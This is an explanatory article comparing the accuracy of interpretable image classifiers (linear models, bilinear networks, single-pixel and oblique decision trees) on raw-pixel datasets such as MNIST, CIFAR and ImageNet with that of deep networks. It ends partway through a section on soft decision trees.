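# How accurate fully transparent classifiers are on images given as raw pixels

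## What is a fully transparent image classifier, and what is it compared with?

An image classifier is a procedure that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its makers fit it to training images that people have labelled, then measure its accuracy as the share of separate test images it labels correctly. Since 2012, when a deep network named AlexNet won the field's main competition, the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can say what most of those numbers do. Other researchers build classifiers whose workings a person can read, such as weighted sums of pixels, decision trees, logical rules and circuits of logic gates. Experiments can show how much accuracy these classifiers lose when they receive only the picture, without human-designed measurements. The results bear on the computer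 scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones.

### Raw pixels and hand-built features

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel, and a colour picture is three such grids, for red, green and blue. A classifier with raw-pixel input starts from those numbers. The older approach starts from hand-built features, which are quantities computed from the image by a procedure people designed, such as the number of edges running in each direction in each part of the image. These features can raise accuracy, but they can also make a classifier harder to understand. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models often match deep networks only after heavy engineering of their inputs, and a weight is hard to interpret when the quantity it multiplies is obscure.

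Almost every system changes the pixels before classifying them, but some changes still leave the input raw. Rescaling the values, say by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, keeps the content of the image. Thresholding removes some of it, but models built from logic need inputs that are 0 or 1. The networks in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) compare each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the thresholds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With one bit per threshold, a value of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. This is called thermometer encoding because the ones fill up from the lowest threshold, as mercury rises in a thermometer. Fine shades disappear, but each bit still depends on a single pixel, so the input is still raw. Cropped images also count as raw. Photographs in large collections differ in size, so programs usually resize them and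 cut out a square, which discards the margins but adds no description of the image.

Data augmentation changes only the training set. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) uses a typical recipe, which pads each small photograph by four pixels, cuts out a randomly placed square of the original size and sometimes mirrors it. Test images are only rescaled. Augmentation draws on human knowledge, such as the fact that a cat moved two pixels to the left is still a cat, but the finished classifier still goes from raw pixels to a label. It can change scores a lot, so two models are comparable only if both were trained with it. In the results table of *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, elastic distortions of the training images cut one two-layer network's error on handwritten digits from 1.6 to 0.7 percent.

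A score on deskewed images does not count as a raw-pixel score, however simple the classifier. Deskewing finds the main axis of a handwritten digit and shifts the rows of pixels until that axis is upright. This is a human-designed computation over the whole picture, and it is applied to test images too. On the same digits, it reduced another small network's error rate from 4.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

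### The datasets and the measures

MNIST contains 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, half from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students. Its makers scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and centred it by its centre of mass, so even the "raw" pixels are preprocessed. A given pixel therefore has much the same role from one image to the next, which helps any model that treats pixels one by one. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a harder replacement in the same format, with ten kinds of clothing in place of the ten digits.

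CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes for CIFAR-10, including airplane, bird, frog and truck, and each has 5,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. Many of its classes are similar, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

The full ImageNet has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The name usually refers to the 1,000-class subset used in the yearly competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This subset is usually said to have 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, the counts given in *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025). Because working with full-size images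 takes a lot of computation, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank every image to 64×64 or 32×32 pixels and kept all the classes and images. The 32×32 version has the same input size as CIFAR but ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers can separate the difficulty of having many classes from the difficulty of having many pixels.

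| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet32x32 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 1,000 | 1.28 million |
| ImageNet64x64 | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | 1.28 million |
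| ImageNet | varies, usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1.28 million |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose true label is the model's first guess. Top-5 accuracy, the ImageNet competition's main measure, counts an image as correct if its true label is among the first five guesses. Many papers report errors, which are 100 percent minus these figures. Blind guessing gets 10 percent top-1 on the ten-class sets and 0.1 percent on ImageNet, so the same accuracy means very different things on the two. The competition's organisers withheld the labels of the test images, and most published ImageNet scores, including most of those in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), come from the 50,000 validation images.

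### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, each a square of learned weights, often three pixels by three. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter thus produces a new grid of numbers, which are high where the picture matches the filter's pattern. A non-linear step follows, typically one that sets negative sums to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting grids. Stacking layers widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a given unit. With 3-by-3 filters, one layer covers three pixels across, two layers cover five, and ten cover twenty-one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes how filters in early layers come to pick out edges and those in later layers complex textures. A last layer turns the final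 grids into one score per class. Training, rather than a human designer, determines the filters by adjusting all the weights together in small steps that reduce the error.

Vision transformers came from language processing. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224-pixel image, and turns each patch into a vector by multiplying its 768 numbers by a learned matrix. As *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes, the network then adds a code for each patch's position, runs the vectors through layers of attention and small ordinary networks, and classifies the result. Attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted average over all patches, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the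 vectors (queries, keys and values) and d is the length of a query. The softmax turns the match between one patch's query and another's key into positive weights that sum to one. These weights depend on the picture, whereas a convolutional filter stays the same for every picture. Any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, but this flexibility means that transformers need more training data. The review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) notes that they do not assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, and that they overtake convolutional networks as the pretraining set grows.

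### Black-box reference scores

The transparent model is compared with a black-box reference, which is a convolutional network or vision transformer. The accuracy gap is the reference's accuracy minus the transparent model's, in percentage points on the same test set. The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of reference network, and most of all on whether that network was trained only on the dataset's own training images or was pretrained on a larger collection.

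*Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) measures the effect of ImageNet pretraining by training a small convolutional network, EfficientNet-B0, with and without it. Starting from random weights, the network reached 94.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.0 percent on CIFAR-100 after 100 passes over the data. With pretraining, it reached 97.4 and 86.1 percent after only 20 passes. The advantage was larger on Tiny ImageNet, at 17.5 points, but that dataset's 200 classes come from ImageNet, so the pretraining had already covered them.

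A larger backbone, the deep network that turns an image into features for a simpler classifier, increases the difference further. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 96.0 percent on CIFAR-100 for a transformer with 7 billion parameters and only a linear layer fitted on top. A transparent classifier with 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 would trail the small network trained from scratch by 26 points, the same network with pretraining by 36, and DINOv3 by 46. The fair comparison for a transparent model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR images is a network trained on the same images. A transparent model that uses a pretrained backbone also benefits from the larger collection, so it should be compared with a pretrained network.

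EfficientNet-B0 is a modest baseline for CIFAR when no outside data is used. Chrabaszcz and colleagues already cited 97 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, compared with about 94 percent for a trained human, so the 76.0 percent on CIFAR-100 is better read as a lower bound on what neural networks can reach than as their best result.

Pretraining does not improve accuracy on MNIST. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) combined plain convolutional networks with different filter sizes and reached up to 99.91 percent accuracy, or nine mistakes in 10,000 images. A pretrained DINOv3 transformer in *Task Matrices* (2025) reached 99.5 percent after all its weights were fine-tuned. On Fashion-MNIST, the best convolutional network in *Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification* (2024) scored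 96.2 percent, half a percentage point above a standard 18-layer one.

In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a modernised transformer on only ImageNet's 1.28 million images and reached 86.0 percent top-1 accuracy, compared with 85.5 for the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. Training method matters almost as much as architecture. *MAPS* (2026) lists the standard checkpoint of the large 2020 transformer at 79.7 percent, below the 81.1 of the smaller version. Wang and colleagues got 84.9 from the 2020 design by using a newer training recipe and larger, 384-pixel inputs. Comparing a transparent model with an old checkpoint therefore makes the gap to black-box models look several points smaller than it is.

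Models trained with outside data score higher. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.3 percent for a model pretrained on billions of images from Facebook and Instagram. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* lists CoCa, an image-and-text model from 2022, at 91.0 percent after fine-tuning, and CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k* (2026) still ranked it first in May 2026.

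| Dataset | Top-1, that dataset's images only | Top-1, pretrained on more data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.91% (An and colleagues) | 99.5% (*Task Matrices*) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.2% (*Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification*) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% (Chrabaszcz and colleagues, citing a 2017 result) | 99.6% (*DINOv3*) |
| CIFAR-100 | at least 76.0% (*Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*) | 96.0% (*DINOv3*) |
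| ImageNet32x32 | 59.0% (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | – |
| ImageNet64x64 | 67.7% (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | – |
| ImageNet | 86.0% (Wang and colleagues) | 91.0% (OpenCodePapers) |

The two scores on shrunken ImageNet date from 2017 and come from short training runs, so they probably understate what a current network would do. The top of the full-size ranking is also uncertain, because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous. Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, note that the best models exceed 95 percent on revised labels. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 625 of the classes and also found that scores depend on label quality and the test protocol. Label problems may partly explain a gap of two or three points between strong ImageNet models, but they cannot explain a gap of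 thirty.

### What "transparent" can mean

A fully transparent classifier is a model in which a person can inspect and state exactly every step from pixel to label, and in which each step says something understandable about the picture. An example is the decision-tree rule "if the pixel in row 14, column 9 is brighter than 128, go left." The second requirement excludes convolutional networks. Anyone who has a network's weights can write out each multiplication exactly, but when a step multiplies 512 values by 512 weights, nobody can say what those values measure.

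Lipton separated three properties that are often conflated under the word "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a medical decision tree is labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns training. One can prove that the fitting procedure for a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks.

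Later authors have used the terms a little differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, since a person could add up five anonymous variables without knowing what any of them stood for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is close to full transparency as defined above and has little to do with training.

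The first two properties are hard to satisfy when the inputs are pixels. A linear classifier for MNIST has one weight per pixel and class, 7,840 in all. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost eleven hours to classify one digit. The same model on 224-pixel ImageNet has about 150 million weights, and classifying one image would take 24 years without a break. Lipton concluded more generally that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or a high-dimensional linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also observed that the path one case takes through an enormous tree can be short, so a person might follow a single prediction without understanding the whole model.

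Decomposability is harder to judge. Each pixel has a plain meaning, the brightness at one spot, but what that brightness indicates about the object changes when the object moves. This is a much bigger problem for photographs than for centred digits. User studies are needed to determine whether people can in fact follow such models.

Researchers also call some models "transparent" when only part of the model is open. Linear models, trees and rules that test pixels, and networks of logic gates that are fixed after training are open all the way from pixel to label. When mathematicians choose the filters in advance, anyone can state what the filters compute, but a learned classifier that uses their output may be as opaque as any other. Some networks score small patches of the image separately and add up the scores. The addition is exact and easy to check, and it shows how much each patch contributed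 to the label, but a deep network still computes each patch's score. A decision tree on top of a backbone makes only the last stage transparent, because the features it tests come from an opaque network. In transformers derived from a compression objective, people can state the mathematical goal that determines each layer's form, but the layers still contain millions of learned weights.

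## How accurate is a classifier that only weighs pixels?

The simplest classifier that is open all the way from pixel to label has one weight for every combination of pixel and class. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the products for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. With the image written as a list of numbers x, the score of class k is

s_k = w_k · x + b_k

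Here w_k is the list of weights for that class, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and b_k is a constant that makes the class more or less likely whatever the picture. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training sets the weights and constants to give the correct labels of the training images high probabilities. A higher score always means a higher probability, so the predicted label depends only on the weighted sums.

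A classifier for pictures two pixels wide and two high shows the arithmetic. It reads the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and chooses between two classes, "vertical bar" and "horizontal bar". The weights are (1, −1, 1, −1) for vertical and (1, 1, −1, −1) for horizontal, and both constants are zero. A picture with a bright left column might have the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2). Its vertical score is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and its horizontal score is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0. Since exp(1.4) is about 4.06 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "vertical bar" is 4.06/5.06, or about 80 percent, so the classifier labels the picture "vertical bar".

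### Weights as templates

Each class has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a picture too. The class's score is high when bright pixels fall on positive weights and dark pixels on negative ones, so it measures how well the image matches that template. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a reproduction of Stanford course notes, compares this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture. A linear classifier similarly compares the new picture with others, but uses one learned picture per class instead of thousands of stored ones.

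On MNIST, the template for 0 is typically a ring of positive weights around a strongly negative centre, because ink in the middle is good evidence against a zero. Most of the other templates look less like their digits, because the weights encode what separates one digit from the other nine. A template can therefore have large weights where its own digit has no ink.

The CIFAR-10 templates are blurs of colour. The horse template seems to have two heads, one at each end, because some horses in the training photographs face left and others face right. The car template is red, which suggests, according to the Stanford notes, that the dataset has more red cars than cars of any other colour. In a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson (2019) used the two-headed horse to illustrate that one template cannot capture several distinct forms of a class.

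### Accuracy from MNIST to ImageNet

A linear classifier gets about 92 percent of MNIST's test digits right, an error rate of about 8 percent. In 1998, the dataset's makers reported a 12 percent error rate for a linear classifier on raw pixels. Deskewing the digits and cropping them to 20 by 20 pixels lowered the error rate to 8.4 percent. They also trained 45 weighted sums, one for each pair of digits, and combined the outputs, which gave an error rate of 7.6 percent without deskewing.

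Recent runs reach about the same level with ten weighted sums and no deskewing. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) trained one logistic classifier per digit to separate that digit from the other nine, and reported 91.7 percent accuracy. The decision rule has the same form as in 1998, and the training and test images are the same, so the four-point improvement comes from the fitting procedure. The best convolutional networks are 8.2 points more accurate, making nine mistakes in 10,000 digits compared with about 830 for the logistic classifiers.

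The gap is far larger on small photographs. Clawdemy's *Summary*, a page from an online course, reports that a linear classifier reaches close to 40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. This figure is approximate because it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. It is about four times the accuracy of random guessing and about 57 points below the 97 percent that convolutional networks had reached by 2017.

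There appears to be no published score for a linear classifier on raw pixels for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The closest result for ImageNet is from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of the 50-layer convolutional network ResNet-50. To keep the number of weights manageable, they pooled each channel into a single number. At the input this left three numbers per picture, one for each colour, and the linear classifier was wrong on 99 percent of the validation images. That result therefore tests overall colour rather than raw pixels. At the network's last block, a linear classifier was wrong on only 31 percent, so weighted sums can separate a thousand classes fairly well when given good features.

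Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a linear model trained on raw ImageNet pixels, perhaps because the model would need 150 million weights for full-size images. At 32 by 32 pixels it would need only about 3 million, which is small by current standards, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues used wide residual networks, a kind of convolutional network, for the baselines on their shrunken ImageNet. Judging by CIFAR-10, a reasonable guess for the linear model's accuracy is a few percent.

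### Using fewer pixels

A person who wants to read a linear classifier would like most of its weights to be zero. The usual way to get there is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of all the weights to the quantity that training minimises:

training error + λ Σ |w|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes a weight toward zero with the same force however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays nonzero only if moving it toward zero would raise the training error faster than it would lower the penalty. A penalty on squared weights pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small nonzero weights.

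*Empowering Bayes* compared four ways of fitting the MNIST weights. Two are logistic regression with and without an L1 penalty. The other two are Bayesian. The global-local model shrinks all weights towards zero but lets individual weights avoid much of the shrinkage, while the paper's own method makes each weight avoid it either almost entirely or hardly at all.

| Method | Test accuracy | Weights smaller than 0.01 | Weights smaller than 0.001 |
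|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.7% | 17% | 10% |
| With L1 penalty | 91.8% | 46% | 38% |
| Bayesian, global-local | 92.1% | 28% | 10% |
| Bayesian, near all-or-nothing | 91.9% | 82% | 82% |

Dropping four-fifths of the weights did not reduce accuracy and left about 140 per digit. Some weights were easy to drop because nearly half of MNIST's 784 pixels lie in the margin around the digit, which is blank in most images. The table counts weights rather than pixels, and a pixel with no weight for the digit 3 may still have a large one for 8.

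Accuracy must fall at some point as a classifier is allowed fewer pixels, but there seems to be no published curve of accuracy against pixel count for a linear classifier on MNIST. Results from other models suggest that accuracy starts to fall only after most pixels have been removed. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (2025) selected 96 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and trained XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees, on those alone. XGBoost reached 97.9 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent with every pixel. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so most of them are redundant. But trees can use combinations of pixels that a weighted sum cannot, so a linear classifier might well lose more accuracy from the same cut.

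*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2021) reports 94.8 percent accuracy using a median of ten pixels per image and only 6,000 training images. Each prediction is a weighted sum of those pixels, but a neural network chooses different pixels for each image, so the sum does not fully explain the prediction. A linear classifier that uses all 784 pixels can reproduce any linear classifier restricted to ten fixed pixels, yet it gets only about 92 percent with ten times the training data. The advantage must therefore come from the selection, which can reveal the label. For example, if the network selected a certain corner only for sevens, the selection alone would identify a seven.

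Even a small, fixed set of pixels is not a set of meaningful features. When two neighbouring pixels carry the same information, an L1 penalty barely favours one over the other, so a slightly different training sample may change which one is kept. A reader can infer from the surviving weight that something near that pixel matters, but not whether it is a stroke, a corner or the end of a loop.

People could still recognise most MNIST digits from the 96 selected pixels, but on photographs a classifier can be accurate using a small share of pixels that mean nothing to a person. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) kept only the tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet picture that mattered most to a trained network, set the rest to zero and trained new networks on the result. The new networks lost little accuracy, although people could not make out what the remaining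 pixels showed. Here too, a network chose the pixels separately for each image, so part of the signal may come from which pixels it chose.

### Why one template per class fails

Suppose the template for the digit 1 has weights of +1 on a vertical stroke two pixels wide and twenty high, and −1 on the three columns on each side, where other digits tend to have ink. A 1 that exactly fills the stroke, with every pixel at full brightness, scores 40. If the same 1 moves one pixel to the right, half of its ink falls on negative weights and the score is 0. If it moves two pixels, the score is −40.

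Training on shifted examples does not solve this, as the four-pixel pictures show. At full brightness, the left bar (1, 0, 1, 0) and the right bar (0, 1, 0, 1) together cover every pixel exactly once, and so do the top bar (1, 1, 0, 0) and the bottom bar (0, 0, 1, 1). To label all four pictures correctly, the vertical score minus the horizontal score has to be positive for both vertical bars and negative for both horizontal ones. But this difference is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its total over the two vertical bars equals its total over the two horizontal bars, whatever the weights are. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so no linear classifier can get all four pictures right.

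The argument also applies to larger images. If a shape can appear at any position, wrapping round at the edges, a linear classifier's average score for it over all positions depends only on how much ink it contains. The classifier therefore cannot correctly label two different shapes at every position if they contain equal ink.

MNIST mostly avoids the problem because its makers centred the digits. Deskewing also removes their slant, which may explain why it lowered the linear classifier's error from 12 to 8.4 percent. Using more templates helps too. In the 1998 tests, a nearest-neighbour classifier that kept all 60,000 training digits had an error of 5.0 percent on raw pixels, compared with 12 percent for the linear classifier. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are not centred in this way, and they also vary in pose, colour and background.

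### Weighing pairs of pixels

Squaring a single weighted sum is enough to separate the left and right bars from the top and bottom bars, which no linear classifier can do. The vertical template gives 2 for the left bar and −2 for the right bar, and both squares are 4. It gives 0 for the top and bottom bars, so their squares are 0.

Written out, the square is a sum of products of pixels, such as −2 times the top-left pixel times the top-right one. A classifier of this type has a weight for every pair of pixels, and each class score is a quadratic form:

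s = xᵀQx = Σ q_ij x_i x_j

Here q_ij is the weight for the product of pixels i and j. MNIST's creators tried a version of this in 1998. They reduced each digit to 40 weighted sums of its pixels, multiplied every pair of these sums, and fitted a linear classifier to the products. Its error was 3.3 percent, compared with 12 percent for a linear classifier on the pixels alone.

Bilinear networks learn such quadratic forms directly. A bilinear layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are learned weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit is the product of two weighted sums, and a last set of weights combines the units into class scores. An ordinary network instead applies a non-linear function to each sum, which makes it hard to trace how the inputs interact. In a network with one bilinear layer, each class score is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so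 the network reduces exactly to one matrix Q per class.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, made these matrices readable by splitting each into its eigenvectors, a set of mutually perpendicular templates v_i with strengths λ_i called eigenvalues. The score of a class becomes

s = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

The split is exact. A template with a positive eigenvalue counts as evidence for the class, and one with a negative eigenvalue counts against it. Because the match between image and template is squared, a template contributes strongly if the image matches either its positive or its negative regions, but matches to both cancel out.

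*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper from the same year, reported a validation accuracy of 98.05 percent on MNIST, or 98.34 percent with random noise added to the input of each layer during training. That cuts the accuracy gap from about eight points to about one and a half. Deleting all but ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percent, so ten squared templates per digit are enough for most of the performance, compared with the linear classifier's one plain template per digit.

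Many of these templates are easy to recognise. For the digit 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues pick out the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two pick out the bottom curve. A typical template with a negative eigenvalue matches an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a flat stroke. On Fashion-MNIST the main eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. The templates can also explain individual mistakes. Pearce and colleagues found that the network had labelled one 2 as a 7 because its flat top and steep diagonal matched the main template for 7 better than the curved templates for 2.

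Good-looking pictures are weak evidence that a method has found what a model computes, so a test with a known answer is more convincing. Pearce and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a digit resembled one particular target image or that image's negative. The weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target. The eigenvectors also exposed faults in networks trained without noise, which had large weights on edge pixels that are bright in fewer than 1 percent of the images. Using only the weights, the researchers built a pattern confined to those pixels that made the network mislabel digits when added to the input.

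Some eigenvectors have no single meaning. In the earlier paper, the images that most strongly matched the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The network still told the two digits apart, probably because a negative eigenvector detected the horizontal bar of the 4 and cancelled the match. A reader who examined each eigenvector separately would misunderstand how the network distinguishes these digits.

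Squaring doesn't solve the position problem in general either. When Pearce and colleagues trained on digits shifted by up to seven pixels, the network learned separate eigenvectors for the same pattern in different places, and more of them mattered. They tested their image classifiers only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where objects are centred, so the accuracy of a readable bilinear classifier on photographs is unknown. Stacking layers would add power, but each layer multiplies the number of templates. With 300 units per layer, one bilinear layer gives up to 300 eigenvectors per class and two layers give up to 90,000.

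## How accurate are decision trees and forests that test pixels?

A decision tree classifies a picture by a series of yes-or-no tests, in which each result determines the next test, whereas a linear classifier applies the same weights to every picture. The picture starts at the top node, the root, and goes left or right at each test until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class label.

### Testing one pixel at a time

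In an axis-aligned tree, each node compares one pixel with a threshold. Three nodes are enough to tell apart typical examples of the digits 0, 1, 7 and 8. With brightness from 0 to 255, and counting rows and columns from the top left, the tests could be:

- Root: if row 14, column 14 is brighter than 128, go to node A, otherwise to node B.
- Node A: if row 9, column 10 is brighter than 128, the label is 8, otherwise 1.
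- Node B: if row 18, column 8 is brighter than 128, the label is 0, otherwise 7.

A typical 0 has no ink at its centre, so it goes to node B. Its left side passes through row 18, column 8, where the brightness might be 240, so the tree labels it 0. The whole reason for the label is that the image has no ink in the middle and some at the lower left. But if the same 0 moves three pixels to the right, its left side misses column 8 and the tree labels it 7.

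Decision trees can separate some classes that no linear classifier can. In pictures two pixels wide and two high, for example, a tree can tell vertical bars from horizontal ones by testing the top-left pixel and then the bottom-left one. The bar is vertical if both are bright or both are dark, and horizontal if they differ.

Finding good tests is the hard part. The problem of building the best tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The standard algorithm, CART, therefore chooses one test at a time. It measures how mixed the labels at a node are by the Gini impurity

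I = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)

where p_k is the share of the node's training images with label k. Two equally common labels give 0.5 and a single label gives 0. CART tries every pixel and threshold, keeps the split that lowers the impurity most, and repeats the process on each half. Afterwards it prunes branches that don't help on held-out images.

On MNIST, decision trees that test single pixels are large and only modestly accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2019) reports 88.0 percent accuracy for two versions of CART and 88.3 percent for another algorithm, C5.0. The trees were 18 or 19 levels deep and had between 800 and 950 leaves. They were about four percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier, which uses all 784 pixels, while a tree of depth 19 tests at most 19 pixels in any one image.

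Better methods of searching for a tree help little. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues re-optimised all the tests in a finished CART tree, accuracy rose only to 88.5 percent. Methods that look for the best possible tree are usually limited to a depth of about four, or 16 leaves. On a smaller digit dataset with 64 numbers per image, one such method had a published accuracy of 54.7 percent, compared with more than 80 percent for greedy trees that could grow deeper. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) ran an evolutionary search on MNIST that took more than an hour and reached 58.2 percent at depth 8.

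### Testing weighted sums of pixels

An oblique tree replaces the single pixel with a weighted sum. At node i, an image x goes right if

w_i · x + b_i > 0

and left otherwise. Each node is thus a small linear classifier with its own template, and the tree determines which template comes next. This should suit images better, because neighbouring pixels are correlated and Gabidolla, Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Improved Multiclass AdaBoost Using Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, describe axis-aligned trees as poorly suited to correlated inputs.

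Older methods could not find good weights. OC1, which starts from a random guess and changes one weight at a time, averaged 74.3 percent on MNIST in the 2019 comparison, well below the single-pixel trees. In 2018, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali introduced a much better method, tree alternating optimisation (TAO), in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*.

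TAO starts from a tree with a fixed shape and possibly random weights, and improves it level by level. Nodes on the same level receive different images, so TAO can adjust each one without affecting the others. At a decision node, it sends every training image that reaches the node down both branches and checks which branch leads to the correct label. If only the left branch does, the image gets the temporary label "left". Choosing the node's weights is then an ordinary two-class problem, which TAO solves approximately by logistic regression. At a leaf, it picks the most common label among the images that arrive. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali proved that the final tree makes no more training errors than the initial one, though it may not be the best possible tree.

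The sparse version adds an L1 penalty on the weights of all the nodes, so TAO minimises

training loss + λ Σ_i ‖w_i‖₁

As in a linear classifier, the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so each node depends on a subset of the pixels. The penalty also shrinks the tree. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) explains that a node whose weights are all zero sends every image the same way, so TAO can delete it.

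Zharmagambetov and colleagues got 94.7 percent on MNIST from such a tree, with depth 8 and an average of 178 leaves. It has a fifth as many leaves as the best single-pixel tree and makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

Panda and colleagues improved on this with a different training method. Gradient descent, the small-step training used for neural networks, doesn't work directly on a tree with yes-or-no tests, because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no decision. Earlier methods therefore trained an approximation that differed slightly from the final tree. Panda and colleagues rewrote the tree as a neural network that gives exactly the same answers, with one trainable weight for each weight in the tree. At depth 8, their trees averaged 96.2 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.1 for TAO and 94.0 for a method with approximate gradients. That is about four points better than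 a linear classifier and 3.7 points below the best convolutional networks.

The remaining errors do not come from a lack of capacity. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) built an oblique tree with 278 weighted sums that labels every MNIST training digit correctly, though this does not measure its accuracy on new digits. Panda and colleagues' trees labeled 98.8 percent of the training digits correctly, 2.6 points more than on the test set.

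Provably optimal oblique trees are still far from this scale. *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with MaxSAT* turns the search for the best tree into a logic problem for an automatic solver, but each node can give nonzero weights to at most two inputs.

Weighted sums make the tree smaller but each test much harder to follow. At five seconds per step, a person could follow an image through a 19-level single-pixel tree in about a minute and a half. An oblique tree of depth 8 with no zero weights needs 8 × 784 = 6,272 multiplications, which would take almost nine hours. Displaying each node's weights as a picture is more practical. A reader would then examine eight pictures for one prediction and up to 255 for the whole tree.

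### Soft trees and distillation

A soft tree sends each image both ways, with different probabilities. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, computed the probability of going right at node i as

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i · x + b_i)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

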